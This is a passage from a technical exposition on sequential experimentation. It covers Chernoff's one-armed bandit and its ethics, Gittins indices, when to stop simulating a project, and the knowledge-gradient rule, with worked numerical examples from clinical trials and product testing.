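for some value of θ. With 10,000 patients and a standard cure rate of 50%, this is about 19 cures. Earlier work had established only that the loss is of the order of σ√N, without the constant.

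To find the constant, Adusumilli treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the prior that makes the loss from having to learn as large as possible. In the numerical solution, this prior has only two values. In the example, the new drug's cure rate is 48.75% with probability 58.5%, and 50.85% otherwise. Adusumilli proves that no rule can do better than the constant and believes, but does not fully prove, that some rule attains it whatever the distribution of the results.

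The constant lets us measure how far popular rules are from the best possible. Thompson sampling gives each patient the new drug with probability equal to the current probability that it is better. Adusumilli tests it on a website with 5,000 visitors, where the current version turns 5% of visitors into customers and the quality of the new version is unknown. Its worst-case loss is about 80% above the best possible, even with a well-chosen prior. Averaged over a normal prior, its loss is generally twice the minimum. It does worse because it sometimes chooses the known option even when the new one looks better, which gives up both reward and information. Always using the new option when it looks better reduces the average loss by 15 to 20%.

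Another popular rule, MOSS, uses the new option as long as its estimate plus a margin is above the standard. Its textbook version has a worst-case loss about 110% above the best possible. Adusumilli describes the margin as √(2 ln(N/n)) standard errors, which keeps only the leading term of Chernoff's early approximation. The margin is 3.0 standard errors at 1% of the horizon and 1.18 at half the horizon, compared with 2.05 and 0.56 for Chernoff's boundary. MOSS therefore keeps trying a bad option for too long. When Adusumilli replaces the 2 with the best constant, the worst-case loss comes within 7 to 10% of the minimum, so the form of the rule works well, but the best constant depends heavily on the prior.

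*Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments* (Wager and Xu, 2021) studies rules that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the results so far. Some of these rules change the probabilities too gradually to drop a bad option fast enough, so their loss stays well above zero even when the gap is large, while the best achievable loss approaches zero. Thompson sampling with a very wide prior avoids this and comes close to the best possible loss when there are two unknown options. But in one-armed problems, Wager and Xu prove that its probability of choosing the better option can swing between very small and very large values, even when the gap is large. With so wide a prior, the first few results determine the belief, and a handful of patients can easily be lucky or unlucky. The new drug might go from near-certain use to near-certain rejection and back within a few patients.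 Chernoff's rule avoids these swings because it uses the new drug without interruption until it switches, once, to the standard drug.

### Ethics and controls

Chernoff had doubts about using the model in medicine because it has doctors knowingly give some patients a drug they currently believe to be worse. In the example, patient 101 may receive a drug that has cured 41 of the first 100, when the standard cures half. Chernoff thought it hard to imagine a reasonable experiment that never does this, since every trial would otherwise end if the drug failed in the first patient. But he wrote that he did not know the field well enough to discuss the ethical problem properly.

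He did suggest a way to quantify the objection, which is to add a penalty whenever a patient receives a drug with a lower estimated cure rate than the standard, in proportion to the difference. Under the early approximation, a penalty equal to the expected shortfall counts each such patient twice. The nominal significance level at which the doctor switches then becomes 4t/N instead of 2t/N, which is the same as halving N. After 100 patients in the example, the limit for the cure rate rises from about 40% to 41%. To make the doctor much more cautious, the penalty would have to be many times larger than the shortfall. A rule that forbids treatment with any drug that looks worse amounts to an infinite penalty, and it gives up the later patients' gains altogether.

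Maximising the total number of cures also ignores how losses and benefits are divided among patients. The early patients bear the expected losses, and later patients receive most of the benefit. Someone who thinks that a doctor owes each patient the treatment that currently looks best will reject the objective itself, whatever the values of N and σ.

Chernoff also doubted that the standard drug's cure rate can be treated as known. The model assumes that the rate is the same in this clinic this year as in the records. If the patients are healthier than before, a useless new drug will look good, and the doctor may never find out, because the rule never returns to the standard drug while the new one looks good. Giving a control group the standard drug at the same time protects against this. Pairing each new-drug patient with a control leaves the mathematics unchanged, except that the horizon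 becomes N/2 pairs.

Chernoff criticised the idea that a control group always requires pairs of patients. Giving the two treatments in a ratio of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 can be more efficient, and he expected ethical considerations to favour such ratios too. If the old drug's cure rate is also unknown, the doctor can learn from using either drug. The argument for making a switch final then fails, and it may be right to return to a drug with a lower estimated cure rate because few patients have tried it. Chernoff wrote in 1967 that little was known about the solution when both cure rates are unknown.

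## The one-armed bandit with discounted rewards: the Gittins index

Chernoff's doctor no longer has to specify the number of patients, N, if the sequence is endless and each patient counts only d times as much as the one before. One can interpret d as the probability, after each patient, that the doctor continues with the same two drugs rather than replacing both with a better one. The expected number of cures before the replacement then equals the discounted total. With d = 0.99, the doctor expects to treat 100 patients before the replacement.

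The switch to the standard drug is again final, so it is worth m/(1 − d). With t = n0 + n as before, the value of the best plan is

V(μ, t) = the larger of m/(1 − d) and μ + d·E[V(μ + σ̃Z, t + 1)], with σ̃ = σ/√(t(t + 1))

### The sure payoff that is just as good

The value of m at which the new drug and the standard are equally good choices is here called the Gittins index of the new drug, after the statistician John Gittins. The doctor should use the new drug as long as its index is above m.

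The index is also an average. Suppose the doctor uses the new drug for T patients, where T may depend on the results, and then switches. Setting the value of the best such plan equal to m/(1 − d) and solving for m gives

G = the maximum over T ≥ 1 of E[x₁ + d·x₂ + … + d^(T−1)·x_T] / E[1 + d + … + d^(T−1)]

The Gittins index is the highest payoff per discounted patient that the doctor can get by choosing when to stop using the drug. It exceeds the current estimate μ because the doctor stops after bad results and continues after good ones.

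Adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the index, and multiplying every payoff by a positive constant multiplies the index by that constant. For a normal belief, the index is therefore μ plus σ times a bonus that depends only on t and d.

Two simple calculations put limits on the bonus. Suppose first that the doctor must decide for good after a single result. The shortfall x = m − μ at which trying the drug breaks even then satisfies

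x = [d/(1 − d)] · σ̃Ψ(x/σ̃)

A doctor who can decide later does at least as well, so the true bonus is at least x. Replacing σ̃ with the prior standard deviation σ0 gives the break-even shortfall if one result revealed θ exactly, which is an upper limit on the true bonus. With σ = 1 and a prior worth 10 observations, the limits are 0.086 and 0.285 when d is 0.9, and the exact bonus is 0.131. When d is 0.99, the limits are 0.164 and 0.544, and the exact bonus is 0.353. Planning for only one result therefore gives less than half of the true bonus when d is 0.99, again because the value of a batch of observations is S-shaped.

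In the clinic σ is about 0.5, so these bonuses are halved. Suppose the doctor thinks that the new drug cures 40% of patients, a belief worth 10 observations, and the standard cures 50%. With d = 0.99 the index is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58, and the doctor should try the new drug. With d = 0.9 it is 0.47, and the doctor should not. (Treating cures as normal is rough with so few patients.)

### Why uncertainty raises the index and noise lowers it

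Yao proves both effects with a short argument in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*. Suppose two doctors have the same prior, but one sees noisier results. The other can add random noise to her results to make them equally noisy, then use the first doctor's strategy. The added noise averages zero, so it does not change the expected payoff. Cleaner results are therefore never worth less, and the index never rises with the noise.

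Doubling the prior standard deviation while the noise stays the same at least doubles the bonus. Doubling both standard deviations is just a change of units, so it exactly doubles the bonus, and returning the noise to its original level cannot lower it. In Yao's table for d = 0.99, a prior worth 10 observations is 3.2 times as wide as one worth 100, and its bonus is 6.4 times as large. Bather proved the same property in 1983 for the continuous version of the problem.

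### Formulas for the bonus

Working backwards from a distant final period gives the exact numbers, but it takes a long time when d is close to 1 because that period has to be very far away. Working in continuous time is a shortcut. Let r = −ln d be the discount rate per observation, which is about 0.01 when d is 0.99.

The easiest case is a belief so firm that its variance hardly changes over the roughly 1/r observations that matter. The estimate then moves like a random walk with steps of standard deviation ε = σ/t. Let W(x) be the value of being free to continue when the estimate is x below the standard. Each further observation loses x, so while continuing is right

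½ε²W″ − rW − x = 0

The solution that stays sensible for very good options is W = −x/r + A·exp(x√(2r)/ε). At the point where the doctor gives up, W and its slope are both zero, as at Chernoff's boundaries. These two conditions give

x = ε/√(2r) = σ/(t√(2r))

Over 1/r observations the estimate typically wanders a distance of ε/√r, and the bonus is about 70% of that.

In the general case the variance does shrink along the way, and the answer depends on s = 1/(rt), the number of observations that matter in the future divided by the number already behind the belief. The bonus is h(s) posterior standard deviations, each σ/√t. Brezzi and Lai fitted this formula to numerical solutions:

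| s | h(s) |
|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | √(s/2) |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.49 − 0.11/√s |
| 1 to 5 | 0.63 − 0.26/√s |
| 5 to 15 | 0.77 − 0.58/√s |
| above 15 | √(2 ln s − ln ln s − ln 16π) |

The top row is the firm-belief result. The bottom row is Chernoff's early approximation for a fixed number of patients, with N replaced by 1/r. A doctor who has seen few patients and discounts at 1% behaves like one who expects 100 patients.

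The true bonus is smaller than the continuous-time bonus, because continuous time lets the doctor stop between observations. Chernoff's correction subtracts 0.583σ̃, where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the next change in the estimate. The number 0.583 is the average distance, in standard deviations of a step, by which a random walk with normal steps overshoots a distant line. For a walk with steps of fixed size, the average is 0.5, which is the half grid step in Chernoff and Petkau's method. The proof of the correction assumes that observations are equally spaced in the transformed time. Here the spacing shrinks as the belief becomes more precise, so Yao justifies the correction only informally.

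Chick and Gans, whose work on simulation comes later in this section, recomputed the curve and recommend a different fit between s = 1/7 and s = 100:

bonus = σ√r · exp(−0.02645(ln s)² + 0.89106 ln s − 0.4873)

The next table compares all of these with the exact bonus for σ = 1.

| d | Prior worth | Exact bonus | Brezzi–Lai | Brezzi–Lai, corrected | Chick–Gans fit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
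| 0.5 | 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0085 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.131 | 0.119 | 0.064 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0218 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.353 | 0.185 | 0.130 | 0.359 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0549 | 0.0380 | 0.0322 | 0.0555 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
| 0.995 | 10 | 0.430 | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.439 |

When the prior is long compared with 1/r, the Brezzi–Lai formula with the correction is within 3% for d = 0.9 and d = 0.99. With shorter priors it can be less than half the right size, and the correction makes it worse. The error comes from the middle rows of the formula. Yao proved that the uncorrected continuous answer is above the exact one, yet the formula gives 0.185 where the exact bonus is 0.353. The formula also drops from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.24 at s = 0.2, although Bather proved that h never falls as s rises. The Chick–Gans fit fixes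 this and stays within 3% in every row with d of 0.9 or more.

With d = 0.5, only the next few observations matter, so the continuous approximation is too coarse and the corrected formulas are 16% too low. Priors worth very few observations are also a problem. For a prior worth one observation and d = 0.99, the corrected Chick–Gans fit gives a bonus of 1.71, almost the 1.72 that would be right if a single result revealed θ completely. But one result removes only half of the variance, so the formula must be well above the truth there. With a prior this vague, it is better to work backwards through the equation for V.

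### Several unknown options

The index is best known for solving problems with several unknown options. Suppose the doctor has five new drugs, with independent beliefs about each. If a computer tracks 1,000 possible beliefs per drug, the five together have 10¹⁵ combinations, far too many to work through. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that it is optimal to compute each drug's index separately, as if the only choices were that drug and a known standard, and always use the drug with the highest index. The computer then has only 5,000 beliefs to work through.

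The solution surprised people. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who was asked what he would say if told that the problem had been solved. He replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

In 1992 Richard Weber published a short argument that shows why the theorem holds. A gambler faces several slot machines whose owner charges a fee for each play. By the definition of the index, if a machine's fee equals its index, a gambler who plays that machine as well as possible breaks even on average. When bad results push the index below the fee, the gambler would leave, so the owner lowers the fee to the new index. The owner never raises a fee, even after good results. No gambler can expect a profit, and a gambler who never leaves a machine while its index is above its fee breaks even on average.

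The gambler's expected discounted payoffs are thus at most the expected discounted fees. A machine does not change while it is idle, so its fees follow the same falling sequence no matter when the gambler plays it. Discounting gives earlier fees more weight, so always playing the machine with the highest current fee maximizes the total discounted fees. A gambler who does this also never leaves a machine while its index is above its fee, so the expected discounted payoffs equal this maximum. This rule is therefore optimal, and it always plays the machine with the highest index.

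The Gittins index rule can choose an option with a lower estimate. Suppose that σ is 1, option A has an estimate of 0.2 from 100 observations, and option B has an estimate of 0 that is as precise as one from 10 observations. With d = 0.99, A's index is 0.255 and B's is 0.353, so the rule chooses B. With d = 0.9, A's index is 0.216 and B's is 0.131, so it chooses A.

The optimal rule can also settle on the wrong option for good. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) adds up, over all periods, the amount by which the chosen option looks worse than the best-looking one. Under any optimal rule, the expected total is at most d/(1 − d) times the expected difference between the best and the worst option. In the clinic, with a prior worth 10 patients centred on the standard's 50% and d = 0.99, this bound is about 12 cures,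 however many patients follow. Because the total is finite, the doctor tries every option but one only a finite number of times, provided that no two are exactly equal. An unlucky start can therefore make the doctor abandon a better drug permanently. The doctor accepts this because, under discounting, the distant patients who would benefit from a further check count for very little.

### Where the theorem fails

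The fee argument assumes that the sequence of fees doesn't depend on when the gambler plays, which rules out a fixed horizon. With N periods, an option's bonus shrinks as the end approaches, even if nobody plays it. Much simpler statements then become hard to prove. Under discounting, Yao shows that if one of two equally noisy options has both the higher estimate and the more uncertain belief, it is optimal to play that option first. For a fixed horizon, he could only conjecture the same.

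The argument fails when switching has a cost, because an option is then worth more to someone already using it than to someone who would have to switch back to it, and one number per option can't represent both values. Simpler index rules, which add a bonus to each estimate, are close to optimal as d approaches 1 or the horizon grows, and Brezzi and Lai adapted such rules to switching costs.

The index's guarantee of optimality also fails when beliefs about the options are correlated. If the options are neighbouring doses of one drug, trying one dose changes the belief about the next. Scully and Terenin argue that comparing each uncertain option with the sure payoff that would be just as good is still a useful design principle, even where no theorem shows that it is optimal. With correlated beliefs, they recompute every index after each observation. Their rule therefore uses what has been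 learned about all the options, but ignores what observing one option next will reveal about the others.

The evidence for this rule comes mostly from experiments. Xie and colleagues found that it matched or beat most competing methods in searches for the highest point of an unknown function, where each evaluation has a cost. Scully and Terenin reproduce three of the test problems, with 16 random starts each. The rule did best in two and was reasonably competitive in the third. They also describe cases outside gambling and medicine in which the comparison is exactly optimal. For jobs of known length waiting for one machine, it gives the familiar rule of working on whichever job has the least work left.

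Their own version of the theorem assumes bounded payoffs when there is discounting. A normal estimate is unbounded, but they say the theorem can be made somewhat more general. They consider calculating the index for continuous beliefs a major open problem, but the normal case with known noise is much easier than most because rescaling reduces it to a single curve.

### Simulating a project before launching it

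In all of these problems the decision-maker collects payoffs while learning, but a firm that simulates a new factory on a computer earns nothing until it builds the factory. Chick and Gans (2009), in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, ask how long such a firm should go on simulating. Each run gives a noisy reading of the project's unknown net present value θ, but it delays the project's payoff and may cost money. If the firm stops simulating and launches the project, its expected payoff is μ, the current estimate of θ.

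Suppose runs are free and the alternative to launching is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If the estimate is high, each run postpones a large payoff, so there is an upper boundary above which the firm should launch. There is no lower boundary, because when the estimate is far below zero the firm loses nothing by simulating forever. It has no payoff to postpone, and each free run has a small chance of raising the estimate enough to justify launching.

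Chick and Gans prove that in continuous time this upper boundary is the lower boundary of the discounted bandit turned upside down. The reason is a change in the way of counting the bandit's payoffs. A doctor who used the new drug for ever would expect μ0/(1 − d). Switching after T patients adds m − μ_T for every later patient, where μ_T is the estimate at that moment, so the expected total is

{μ0 + E[d^T(m − μ_T)]}/(1 − d)

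Choosing when to abandon a drug therefore means choosing when to collect a discounted payoff of m − μ_T. The firm instead collects μ_T when it launches. Its launch boundary is σ√r·b(1/(rt)), where b is the same curve as in the bandit problem, and the formulas for the bonus also apply here.

In the main example of Chick and Gans, the discount rate is 10% a year, a run takes 20 minutes, and one reading has a standard deviation of 10 million dollars. Discounting reduces a payoff by a factor of e over about 263,000 runs. The firm should launch after 14 runs, less than five hours, if the estimate is then 10 million. If the estimate is 1 million, it should launch only after 663 runs, or 9.2 days, and if the estimate is 100,000, only after 274 days. (The draft of the paper gives 1,973 runs for this last case, but 274 days is about 19,700 runs.) The chance that the launched project has a negative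 value is 0.01% for the estimate of 10 million, 0.5% for 1 million and about 8% for 100,000. The firm is right to accept more doubt when the possible losses are smaller, as Chernoff's buyer does.

Suppose each run now costs one dollar. If the firm can only simulate or launch, launching gives it μ and ends a stream of costs with a present value of c/r, here 263,000 dollars. The launch boundary therefore keeps its shape and moves down by c/r. The firm now launches after 6.3 days with an estimate of 1 million dollars, and after 44 days with an estimate of 100,000 dollars. The one-dollar fee has a noticeable effect because waiting one more run to collect a million dollars loses only about four dollars in interest. For estimates below 263,000 dollars, the fee is larger than the lost interest.

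The fee also creates a lower boundary, because doing nothing is better than paying to simulate a hopeless project forever. The two boundaries meet at 5,120 runs, or 71 days, so the firm should never simulate this project for longer. A known alternative with a positive value has the same effect even when runs are free, because simulating postpones that payoff too. When there is an alternative, Chick and Gans prove only a lower bound on the project's value. They leave open whether the bound equals the exact value, though their simulations gave no sign of a difference.

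A firm can use the same calculation to decide whether to build the simulation. Suppose that building it takes three months and 250,000 dollars, that runs are then free, and that the firm's belief about the project's value has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 5 million dollars. Building the simulation is then worth about 1.7 million dollars. If the mean is 4 million, the gain over launching without a simulation falls to 250,000, and if the mean is above 5.1 million, the firm should launch without one. With the same standard deviation, a firm that already has the simulation should make at least one run unless its mean is above roughly 20 million, because a run takes only 20 minutes.

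Chick and Gans also compare free stopping with a fixed meeting in two months. They allow two weeks between a decision to stop and the launch. With a mean of 0, free stopping adds only 25,000 dollars to the 1.7 million. With a mean of 4 million, it adds 55,000, more than a fifth of the simulation's value of 250,000, because a fixed date delays a project that already looks good.

The index theorem no longer helps when there are several projects, because each project offers a choice between another simulation run and a launch, and a launch ends the search for all of them. Chick and Gans give an example in which every project has a standard deviation of 5 million dollars and an estimate of 20.35 million, just above its own launch boundary. A firm with one such project should launch it at once, but a firm with two should simulate first, because the better of the two is worth 2.8 million more than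 the average one and a day's delay costs less than 6,000 dollars. When to stop simulating a project therefore depends on the other projects. In Scully and Terenin's terms, there is more than one way to take an option a step further, and the better way can depend on the alternatives. Chick and Gans leave open whether any index is optimal for this problem.

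## Several unknown options and a fixed number of observations: the knowledge gradient

The scientist who can test 20 or 30 compounds over a summer gets no reward from the tests themselves. When the money runs out, the scientist picks the compound with the highest estimate, and only that compound's true value counts. Statisticians call this problem ranking and selection. Each test uses part of the budget and has no other cost, so the only decision is which compound to test next.

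Backward induction is impractical with many compounds, as it was with five new drugs. The Gittins index does not help either, because the only reward comes at the end of a fixed number of tests. The usual shortcut is to calculate the value of testing each compound once more as if that test were the last, and then run the test with the highest value.

### The value of one more test

Suppose that the beliefs about the options are independent, so a test of option x changes only the estimate of x. Let R be the highest estimate among the other options. After the test, the scientist takes either x, whose estimate is now μ + σ̃Z, or the best rival, whose estimate is still R. The rival's true value is unknown, but its estimate will not move, and a risk-neutral scientist cares only about the estimate. So R plays the part of the known standard, and the value of the test is

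KG = σ̃Ψ(|μ − R|/σ̃), with σ̃ = σ/√(t(t + 1))

where t is the number of observations behind the belief, including the prior's. This is the knowledge gradient of option x. Here is an example with three options.

| Option | Estimate | σ̃ | Best rival's estimate | Gap divided by σ̃ | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 2 | 0.004 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.083 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

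The scientist should test C, the option that looks worst. A test of C has a 25% chance of raising its estimate above 10, and the average gain in those cases is 1.8. A test of A would change the choice only if it lowered A's estimate below 9, a drop of two of A's standard deviations.

If the noise variance is 18, these figures correspond to priors worth 8, 3.8 and 1 observations. If C's first test leaves its estimate at 8, its σ̃ falls from 3 to 1.73 and its knowledge gradient falls to 0.107, which is still the highest. If a second test also leaves the estimate at 8, the knowledge gradient falls to 0.026 and the rule tests B next. If the first test instead raises C's estimate to 12, C now leads and again has the highest knowledge gradient, 0.107, because a second test might show that the first result was too high. The rule therefore tests leaders as well as challengers when a result could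 plausibly change the choice.

The knowledge gradient shrinks extremely fast as tests accumulate. If an option is half a noise standard deviation from its rival and has had 80 tests, the gap is about 40σ̃ and the knowledge gradient is about 10⁻³⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, and testing any such option then looks equally worthless. Comparing the logarithms of the knowledge gradients avoids the problem.

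### What is known about the rule

Gupta and Miescke proposed choosing observations this way in 1996. The idea attracted little attention until Frazier, Powell and Dayanik studied it in 2008 under the name "knowledge gradient", in *A Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Sequential Information Collection*. They proved that the rule is optimal when the budget is a single observation and in the limit as the budget grows to infinity. For budgets in between, they proved a bound on how far the rule can fall short of the optimum.

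With one observation left, the knowledge gradient is optimal by construction, because it maximises what the scientist wants. Apart from how ties are broken, it is the only rule that is optimal in this case and does not depend on the number of observations left.

With an unlimited budget, the rule eventually finds the best option. Suppose instead that it tested some option only a finite number of times. That option's σ̃ would stay fixed above zero, and its gap would settle because all the estimates settle as data accumulate, so its knowledge gradient would stay above some positive number. But the rule must test at least one other option infinitely often. That option's σ̃ shrinks towards zero, and so does its knowledge gradient, which can never exceed 0.4σ̃. The neglected option would eventually have the higher knowledge gradient and the rule would test it, which contradicts the assumption.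 The rule therefore tests every option infinitely often, and the scientist learns all the true values.

This is a weak guarantee, because testing the options in rotation has the same property. It also depends on normal observations, where a single test always has some chance of changing which option looks best. Suppose instead that each test either succeeds or fails, that the leading drug is known to cure 50% of patients, and that the doctor thinks another drug cures 20%, an estimate that carries the weight of five patients' results. One more cure would raise the estimate only to two in six, or 33%, so the leader stays ahead whatever the next result is, and the other drug's knowledge gradient is exactly zero. The rule might never test that drug, even though four cures in a row would put it ahead.

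For a budget in between, the first observation of any strategy adds at most the highest knowledge gradient, and the rule gains that full amount. Each later observation adds at most 0.4σ̃, its value when the gap is zero, and the rule's own later observations never have negative value. The rule therefore falls short of the best strategy by at most 0.4 times the sum of the largest possible σ̃ for each observation after the first. With two observations in the three-option example, this limit is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is large compared with the first observation's value of 0.45.

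With only two options, the rule is optimal for every budget. Both options have the same gap, so the rule tests the one with the larger σ̃, which removes the most variance from the difference between them. Each further test of an option removes less variance than the one before, so taking the largest reduction every time also gives the largest total. The order of the tests doesn't depend on their results. If the noise is the same for both options, the scientist tests whichever has fewer observations, including those its prior is equivalent to.

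Frazier, Powell and Dayanik also simulated the rule with more options and found that it performed as well as the other methods they tried or significantly better.

### When one result says something about many options

Neighbouring doses of a drug have similar effects, and so do chemically similar compounds, so a test of one should change the beliefs about the others. The beliefs then form a multivariate normal distribution, with a covariance between each pair of options. Let Cov(i, x) be the covariance between the values of options i and x, and Var(x) the variance of the belief about x. One test of x moves every estimate:

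new μ_i = μ_i + b_i·Z, with b_i = Cov(i, x)/√(σ² + Var(x))

Because there is only one reading, a single random number Z determines how all the estimates change. Plotted against Z, each option's new estimate is a straight line with slope b_i, and the scientist will choose the option whose line is highest at the Z that occurs. The highest line changes only at a few crossing points. If the slope of the highest line rises by Δ at a crossing point z, that crossing contributes Δ·Ψ(|z|), and the knowledge gradient is the sum of these contributions.

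Suppose that three doses have the same estimate, that each belief has variance 4, and that the noise variance is 4. The covariance is 3 between neighbouring doses and 2 between the lowest and the highest. Testing the lowest dose gives lines with slopes of 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 that all cross at zero, so the test is worth (1.41 − 0.71) × 0.399 = 0.28. Testing the middle dose gives slopes of 1.06, 1.41 and 1.06 and is worth only 0.14. A good result for the middle dose raises all three estimates by similar amounts, so it reveals little about which dose is best. Someone who treated the beliefs as independent would value every test at 0.56.

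The best option to test can also be one that nobody would choose. Suppose that a firm is choosing between two full-scale processes with equal estimates and independent beliefs of variance 4. A test of either has noise variance 4 and is worth 0.56. The firm also has a laboratory version of the second process, which is sure to be worth 10 less than the full-scale version but whose tests have noise variance 1. One laboratory test is worth 0.71, because its lower noise makes it more informative about the second process than a full-scale test.

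The 2009 paper on correlated beliefs won a Test of Time award, and the citation, which *The Knowledge Gradient* reprints, credits the method's broad applicability for the amount of research that followed. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, in *Online Supplement to “The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs”*, prove that the rule still finds the best option as the budget grows without limit. It need not test every option to do so. The argument rests on what it means for all the knowledge gradients to reach zero. A test of x is worth nothing only if all its slopes are equal, since two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. So in the limit Cov(i, x) is the same for every i, whichever x the scientist might test. The variance of the difference between any two options i and j is

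Var(i) − Cov(i, j) + Var(j) − Cov(i, j)

and both halves of this expression are then zero. The scientist may still be unsure how good the options are as a group, but knows exactly how far apart they are.

In drug discovery, correlations between compounds let chemists learn about many of them from one test. Chemists often start from a base molecule with several sites where they can attach different groups of atoms. With five sites and ten possible groups at each, there are 100,000 compounds. But if each group adds a fixed amount to the molecule's effect, there are only about 50 unknown contributions. Every test then gives information about all the compounds that share a group with the one tested.

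In *The Knowledge-Gradient Algorithm for Sequencing Experiments in Drug Discovery*, Negoescu, Frazier and Powell (2011) applied the rule to 87,120 compounds. The standard calculation could handle only a few thousand, because it needs a covariance for every pair of compounds, here 7.6 billion numbers, and has to sort a full set of lines for every possible test. They reduced the work by storing beliefs about the contributions of the groups and calculating covariances from them as needed. They reported that the correlations greatly reduced the number of tests required.

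The saving depends on the assumption that contributions add up. If two groups interfere, the model will give confident predictions for untested compounds, and some of them will be wrong. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* lists versions of the rule for several kinds of belief, including regression models and models in which only a few of many possible contributions matter. For separate beliefs about each option, it suggests keeping to fewer than about 1,000 options.

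### Learning while earning

A shop that tries out prices, or a doctor with several new drugs, collects a payoff from every observation. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted the knowledge gradient to this case in 2012. Suppose that n periods remain after the present one, and pretend that learning stops after the next observation. From then on the shop would always use the option with the highest estimate. Trying x now gives an expected μ_x in this period. In each of the n later periods it gives the present highest estimate plus KG_x. The present highest estimate is the same whatever the shop tries, so it should choose the option with the largest

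μ_x + n·KG_x

In the three-option example, A scores 10 + 0.004n and C scores 8 + 0.45n. The rule chooses C if at least five periods remain and A otherwise. With discounting and no final period, d/(1 − d) replaces n.

Comparing this rule with the Gittins index shows how much it loses by assuming that learning stops after the next observation. With one unknown option and a known standard, the rule gives the unknown option a bonus equal to the lower limit from the previous section, where a doctor must decide for good after one result. The table compares this bonus with the exact one for d = 0.99 and σ = 1.

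| Prior worth | Knowledge-gradient bonus | Gittins bonus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.353 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.055 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0063 | 27% |

The rule therefore explores too little, especially when the belief is firm. At d = 0.99, the Gittins index was higher for an uncertain option with an estimate of 0 than for a firmer one with an estimate of 0.2. The knowledge gradient of the uncertain option is only 0.0006, so its score is 0.06 and this rule chooses the firmer option.

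In the experiments of Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier, the rule nevertheless competed well with the best-known approximation to the Gittins index. A large error in the bonus can cause little loss, because it matters only when two options are close enough for the bonus to decide between them. But the first experiments covered a limited range of problems. The rule's main attraction was that, unlike the Gittins index, it also works with correlated beliefs, and Ryzhov and colleagues found that it beat many other rules on such problems. In later experiments, however, the rule showed no advantage over simpler rules on correlated options that would justify the heavier computation.

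### When a single test is worth almost nothing

The knowledge gradient is based only on an option's next observation, so it fails when one observation is too noisy to change a decision but a hundred could. Suppose a firm can run 100 tests before choosing a product. Its present product is worth exactly 0. It also has ten minor variants, each with a belief of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.002, and each test of a variant has a noise standard deviation of 0.02. The last option is a bold redesign with mean −1, standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 10, as in the earlier example of a batch that is worthless until it is large.

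The first test of a variant is worth 0.00008 and the first test of the redesign is worth 4 × 10⁻²⁶, so the rule tests a variant. It keeps testing variants until one is so far ahead that another test of any of them would almost certainly not change the choice. Such a lead is unlikely within 100 tests. Perfect knowledge of all ten variants would be worth only 0.003, while 100 tests of the redesign are worth 0.025, eight times as much.

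The cause is the S-shaped value of a batch, which *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* analyses, and the repair is the average value per test mentioned earlier. In this version of the rule, called KG(*), the firm calculates the value of a batch of k tests of each option for every k up to the remaining budget, divides it by k, and keeps the highest result:

KG(*) = the maximum over k of σ̃(k)Ψ(|μ − R|/σ̃(k))/k, with σ̃(k)² = kσ²/[t(t + k)]

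KG(*) then runs one test of the option with the highest average and repeats the calculation with the new estimate and one test fewer. For the redesign, the best batch is the whole budget of 100, which averages 0.00025 per test. A variant's average is highest, at 0.00008, for a single test, because returns diminish from the start when the gap is zero. KG(*) therefore starts with the redesign. If the early results are bad, the redesign's average falls and the firm uses its remaining tests on the variants.

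Planning for a batch of observations also helps when each observation yields a payoff. With a prior equivalent to 100 observations and d = 0.99, a decision-maker who plans for one result accepts a shortfall of up to 0.017. Planning for a batch of about 15 raises this to 0.028, about half of the exact Gittins bonus of 0.055. The rest comes from the freedom to stop partway through the batch.

KG(*) only compares batches that each test a single option, so it misses cases in which testing two options together is worth more than the sum of the two batches' values. Suppose a firm has two bold redesigns and enough budget for one thorough study or two superficial ones. KG(*) values a study of each redesign while holding the other's estimate fixed, so it leaves out what the firm could gain by choosing after both estimates have changed.

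### Other ways to choose the next observation

Several popular rules account for how uncertain the belief is but ignore how much a test would reduce that uncertainty. Expected improvement, a standard method for optimising computer models that are slow to run, scores each option by the average amount by which its true value might exceed the best current estimate. For an option other than the leader, this score is σ_xΨ(gap/σ_x), where σ_x is the standard deviation of the belief. If tests have no noise, one test removes all the uncertainty, so σ̃ equals σ_x and the score equals the knowledge gradient.

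With noise, the two can differ greatly. Expected improvement gives the bold redesign a value of 0.083 and each variant 0.0008, so it correctly tests the redesign. But it would give the redesign the same value if the noise standard deviation were 100 instead of 10. A hundred tests of the redesign would then be worth practically nothing, and the firm should use them all on the variants. KG(*) makes the right first choice in both cases.

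Upper confidence bound methods add a margin to each estimate and choose the option with the highest sum. Powell and Ryzhov found that interval estimation, a 1993 version by the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling, worked particularly well. Its margin is a multiple of the belief's standard deviation. In the three-option example, where the standard deviations are 1.5, 2.2 and 4.2, a multiple above 0.73 leads to C and a smaller one to A, so the choice depends on how the multiple is tuned. The knowledge gradient needs no tuning, but it relies more heavily on the prior and the noise variance.

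Much of the theory of upper confidence bounds concerns regret bounds, which limit how often a rule tests options other than the best one. This makes sense when every observation earns a payoff, but someone rewarded only for the final choice has no reason to avoid testing options that look worse.

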